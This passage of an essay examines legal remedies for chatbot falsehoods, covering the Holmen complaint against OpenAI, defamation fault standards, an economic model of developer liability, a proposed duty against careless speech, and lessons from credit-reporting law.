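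Search gives a model better material, but the model can still misreport it. Google's AI Overviews use search too, and they produced many of the false claims now before the courts. Wolf River says the model added an accusation that wasn't in its sources, and in the Munich case the model attached a real warning to the wrong company.

### The Norwegian complaint

Search seems to have worked better for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT called a murderer. He is not a public figure and has never faced a criminal charge, according to noyb (2025), the Vienna privacy organisation that represents him. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had killed two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The crimes were invented, but ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons, and came close to the real age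 gap between them. Those details might have convinced a reader who knew him slightly, and he told the BBC that some people think there is "no smoke without fire".

Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a template reply. In March 2025 noyb took the case to Norway's data-protection authority, arguing that OpenAI had broken the legal requirement to keep personal data accurate. Holmen didn't have to show that anyone else had seen the answer, a requirement that would probably have defeated a defamation suit.

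By then OpenAI had released a model that searches the web. noyb accepted that this model might be less likely to repeat the story, and BGR reported that ChatGPT's search could now find correct information about Holmen. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version from before it added search, and that search improves accuracy. OpenAI added search before noyb went to the regulator, so the complaint cannot have been the cause. It more likely did so because customers wanted up-to-date answers.

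noyb was not satisfied, partly because the old conversation still existed and partly because the false information might still be somewhere inside the system, where Holmen has no means of looking for it. One of its lawyers, Kleanthi Sardeli, argued that a company may not simply hide false information from users while continuing to process it. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and retrain the model to be accurate about Holmen, and suggested a fine. The authority does not appear to have announced a decision.

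Even if noyb gets everything it asked for, the order will fix only what the model produces about Holmen. Search improved accuracy more generally, but it may have helped him more than it would help most people. Once newspapers had reported his complaint, a search for his name could find articles explaining that the murders never happened. A search for an unknown person might find nothing, or pages about somebody else with the same name.

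An earlier noyb complaint, from April 2024, was about ChatGPT giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure, the kind of error that defamation law does not cover. OpenAI's response here was also a filter. Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children* recounts that OpenAI refused to erase or correct the date, saying that it could not change information already in the system and could only block it in answers to certain prompts.

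### What the law rewards

A court's test for fault affects which fix a developer chooses. In defamation, an employee who corrects a model's answers may create evidence that the company knew about the problem. Henderson and colleagues fear that a company that never examines its model's output could then be safer from lawsuits than one that tries to improve it. They see a similar problem in Section 230, because a system that repeats other people's text word for word may keep its immunity, while one trained to leave out harmful passages may lose it. They also think very broad liability might prevent some companies from releasing models at all.

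Under one proposal, courts would drop the question of state of mind for AI speech and consider whether the developer had used standard practices for reducing false statements. Developers that followed an agreed set of best practices would get a safe harbour from liability. This would reward general fixes, because a practice like basing answers on search results can also reduce false statements about people who have never complained. It would also give developers a checklist. If the list required search, a cheap search system that often picked the wrong pages might comply.

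Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that existing law can already deal with these cases. On this view, a developer is liable if a defamatory statement results from a defective design, or if the design was sound but the developer learned of the statement and kept publishing it. Defamation law has covered unintended errors before. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia case over a telephone directory that printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear".

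A plaintiff usually has to point to a reasonable alternative to show that a design is defective. This requirement would make the whole model's accuracy relevant, even in a suit about one sentence. Someone suing over GPT-6.2 Astra could point to Gemini 4 Argon's much lower hallucination rate. OpenAI would reply that Argon answers far fewer questions, and the court would have to decide how much usefulness a developer must give up for accuracy.

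The industry's own standard helped OpenAI in *Walters*, but negligence law could also demand more than that. According to a treatise on early elevator law that Dickinson describes, following the usual practice did not in itself prove that a builder had taken due care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, a federal appeals court accepted that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. If courts took this approach to AI, even the best developers would have a legal reason to keep improving. A lawsuit would still need an identifiable plaintiff, and public figures would still have to prove actual malice.

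### An economic model of developer liability

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, work out when liability leads a developer to invest in accuracy. Their model has an expert, such as a doctor, who asks an AI system whether a risky treatment is safe for a patient. With probability *ρ* the system has sound information and gives the right answer. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its answer is no better than a coin toss. If the treatment is dangerous with probability *q* and would then cause harm *H*, and the doctor follows the system's advice without checking it, the expected harm is

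*q* × (1 − *ρ*)/2 × *H*

Suppose *q* is 30% and *H* is $200,000. Raising *ρ* by one percentage point then reduces the expected harm by $300 each time a doctor uses the system. If the developer must pay for the harm, it will keep improving the system until another point costs more than $300 per use. If the doctor must pay instead, the developer invests nothing, because doctors in the model cannot see how accurate the system is and so won't pay more for a better one.

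Making the developer liable gives the doctor less reason to check the system's answers. De Chiara and colleagues find that it can be better to hold the doctor liable while the technology is only moderately accurate and checking is worth the effort. Once the technology is good enough for doctors to stop checking, developer liability is better, though the developer still underinvests in accuracy because it ignores part of the benefit to the doctor. Good checking can also make the system worse, because the developer then gains less from improving it. If doctors catch 80% of hallucinations, an extra point of accuracy saves the developer only $60.

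These results support the hope that liability improves accuracy, but the model assumes away most of the ways a developer could limit its liability without making its system more accurate overall. Accuracy is a single number, so the developer cannot make its system more accurate about people than about treaties, and it has no name filter. The model also assumes that every injured patient receives full compensation. If only one in fifty did, the developer's saving from an extra point of accuracy would fall from $300 to $6, and it would be zero for a subject on which nobody could sue.

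The assumption that buyers cannot see accuracy also matters. De Chiara and colleagues show that if buyers can see it, making the doctor liable leads to the ideal investment, because doctors will pay for a system that lowers their liability. Benchmarks like AA-Omniscience have made accuracy partly visible since late 2025. To that extent, customers can already give developers the incentive that, in the paper's model, comes only from developer liability.

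### A legal duty of truth

Most falsehoods give no one grounds to sue, so lawmakers could create a duty that doesn't depend on having a plaintiff. Wachter and colleagues propose a legal duty to minimise "careless speech", their term for subtle errors, oversimplifications and bias. The duty would apply to both general and specialised chatbots, and it would cover errors such as a wrong treaty date.

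They found only fragments of such a duty in European law. The AI Act does not require models to produce true statements, and the EU's revised product liability rules mainly compensate people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. The most promising precedent they found is a 2013 German case. Google's autocomplete had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" to people who typed a businessman's name, and the Federal Court of Justice held that this violated his rights even though the suggestions only reflected what other users had searched for. Google did not have to screen suggestions in advance, but once someone reported a violation, it had to prevent similar ones in future. But the businessman won because the suggestions hurt his reputation, so the case offers little support for a duty to prevent errors that aren't about a particular person.

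Under the proposed duty, developers would have to align their models with reliable and varied sources, report publicly on how they did it, and consult the public on contentious topics. Wachter and colleagues don't want any company or government to be the sole judge of truth, so the duty concerns how a model produces its answers. This partly meets the objection that a truth standard rewards whatever its assessors find credible. But it replaces one proxy with another, because a developer can follow a good procedure and still produce a model that gives false answers. The model could attach ten sources to every answer and misread half of them. It could also present settled facts as open questions, since an answer that mentions both 1648 and 1658 draws on more varied sources than one that gives only the right year.

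The duty would face a serious free-speech challenge in the United States. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices agreed that the Constitution protects some false statements. Henderson and colleagues think courts are unlikely to deny AI output constitutional protection just because a machine produced it. The duty is also risky in practice, because a regulator that decides which sources are representative can influence what chatbots tell people about vaccines or elections, even if it never punishes a particular answer. Wachter and colleagues hope that public participation would prevent this, but organised groups are usually better at taking part than the general public.

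European law leaves more room for limits on business. Wachter and colleagues point out that the EU's top court has allowed many such limits in the public interest, including a rule that stopped a winemaker from advertising its wine as easily digestible. They argue that the damage careless speech does to shared knowledge could justify limits on AI companies too.

A truth duty would still have drawbacks. Dickinson argues that large technology companies tend to shape the laws meant to restrain them, and that detailed rules soon become outdated. Early elevator laws covered details such as rope strength, and many states banned anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet per minute. A truth duty written around today's methods could also become outdated, and Google could afford the reporting more easily than a new competitor.

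### The example of credit reports

American law already imposes a duty of accuracy on credit bureaus, which sell information about people. Before 1970, the bureaus argued that they only compiled what others told them and could not verify it, and courts usually agreed. Congress responded with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". They must also disclose their sources, recheck any item that a consumer disputes, and delete it if they can't verify it. Consumers don't have to prove malice. In 1996 Congress extended some of these duties to lenders and others who supply the data. *What Starbuck v. Google Reveals About AI Liability*, by James Andrews, a professor of business administration, in The Regulatory Review, compares the bureaus' pre-1970 arguments with Google's defence against Starbuck.

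The duty to have reasonable procedures also protects people who never complain, so it is closer to a general fix than anything in defamation law. The Act also helps people find out about errors, because an employer that turns down an applicant over a credit report must tell the applicant. A similar rule for chatbots would help the person who lost a job over a theft that a chatbot made up.

Andrews wants AI developers to be able to trace their models' outputs to verifiable sources, such as licensed news archives and medical databases. This would help with errors copied from a source, but less with fabricated ones, such as the accusations against Starbuck, which Andrews says have no verifiable source. OpenAI also can't simply delete Holmen's supposed murders from a model the way a credit bureau can correct an entry in a file, because the model has no such entry.

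It is also unclear how well the Act worked. Andrews reports that bureaus stopped using unverifiable gossip about people's characters and adapted without the disruption critics had predicted, but he gives no error rates from before or after 1970. A developer could copy the bureaus by making its chatbot say very little about private people, which would meet the duty without improving the model's knowledge of anything. Like the Act, the duty would cover only people unless lawmakers widened it.

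People could also abuse the right to dispute an item. A developer with 100,000 disputes would spend the least by suppressing every disputed claim without checking whether it was true. A politician could then hide a real conviction by disputing it. Henderson and colleagues expect this kind of abuse, which has happened with copyright complaints, and want safeguards against it. Checking every dispute properly, at $200 each, would cost $20 million, twice as much as the general fix in the earlier example. That expense might persuade the developer to buy the general fix after all, but only if the law punished developers for suppressing true claims.

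The free-speech objection is weaker here than for a general duty of truth, at least on private matters. In 1985 the Supreme Court let a company recover damages for a false credit report without proving actual malice, partly because the report concerned no public issue and went to only five subscribers. A chatbot's answer to an employer about a job applicant is fairly similar to that report. But a law that made developers nervous about answering a voter's questions about a senator would probably meet the same objections as a duty of truth.

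Either duty would be harder to game if a regulator tested the models as well as the procedures. Once a model was on sale, the regulator could ask it new questions about randomly chosen people and subjects, much as researchers measured Volkswagen's exhaust on the road. The developer would not know which errors would count, so it would have reason to reduce all of them. The regulator would need an agreed set of right answers, which is easy to find for treaty dates and most drug doses but much harder to find for the oversimplifications that most worry Wachter and colleagues.
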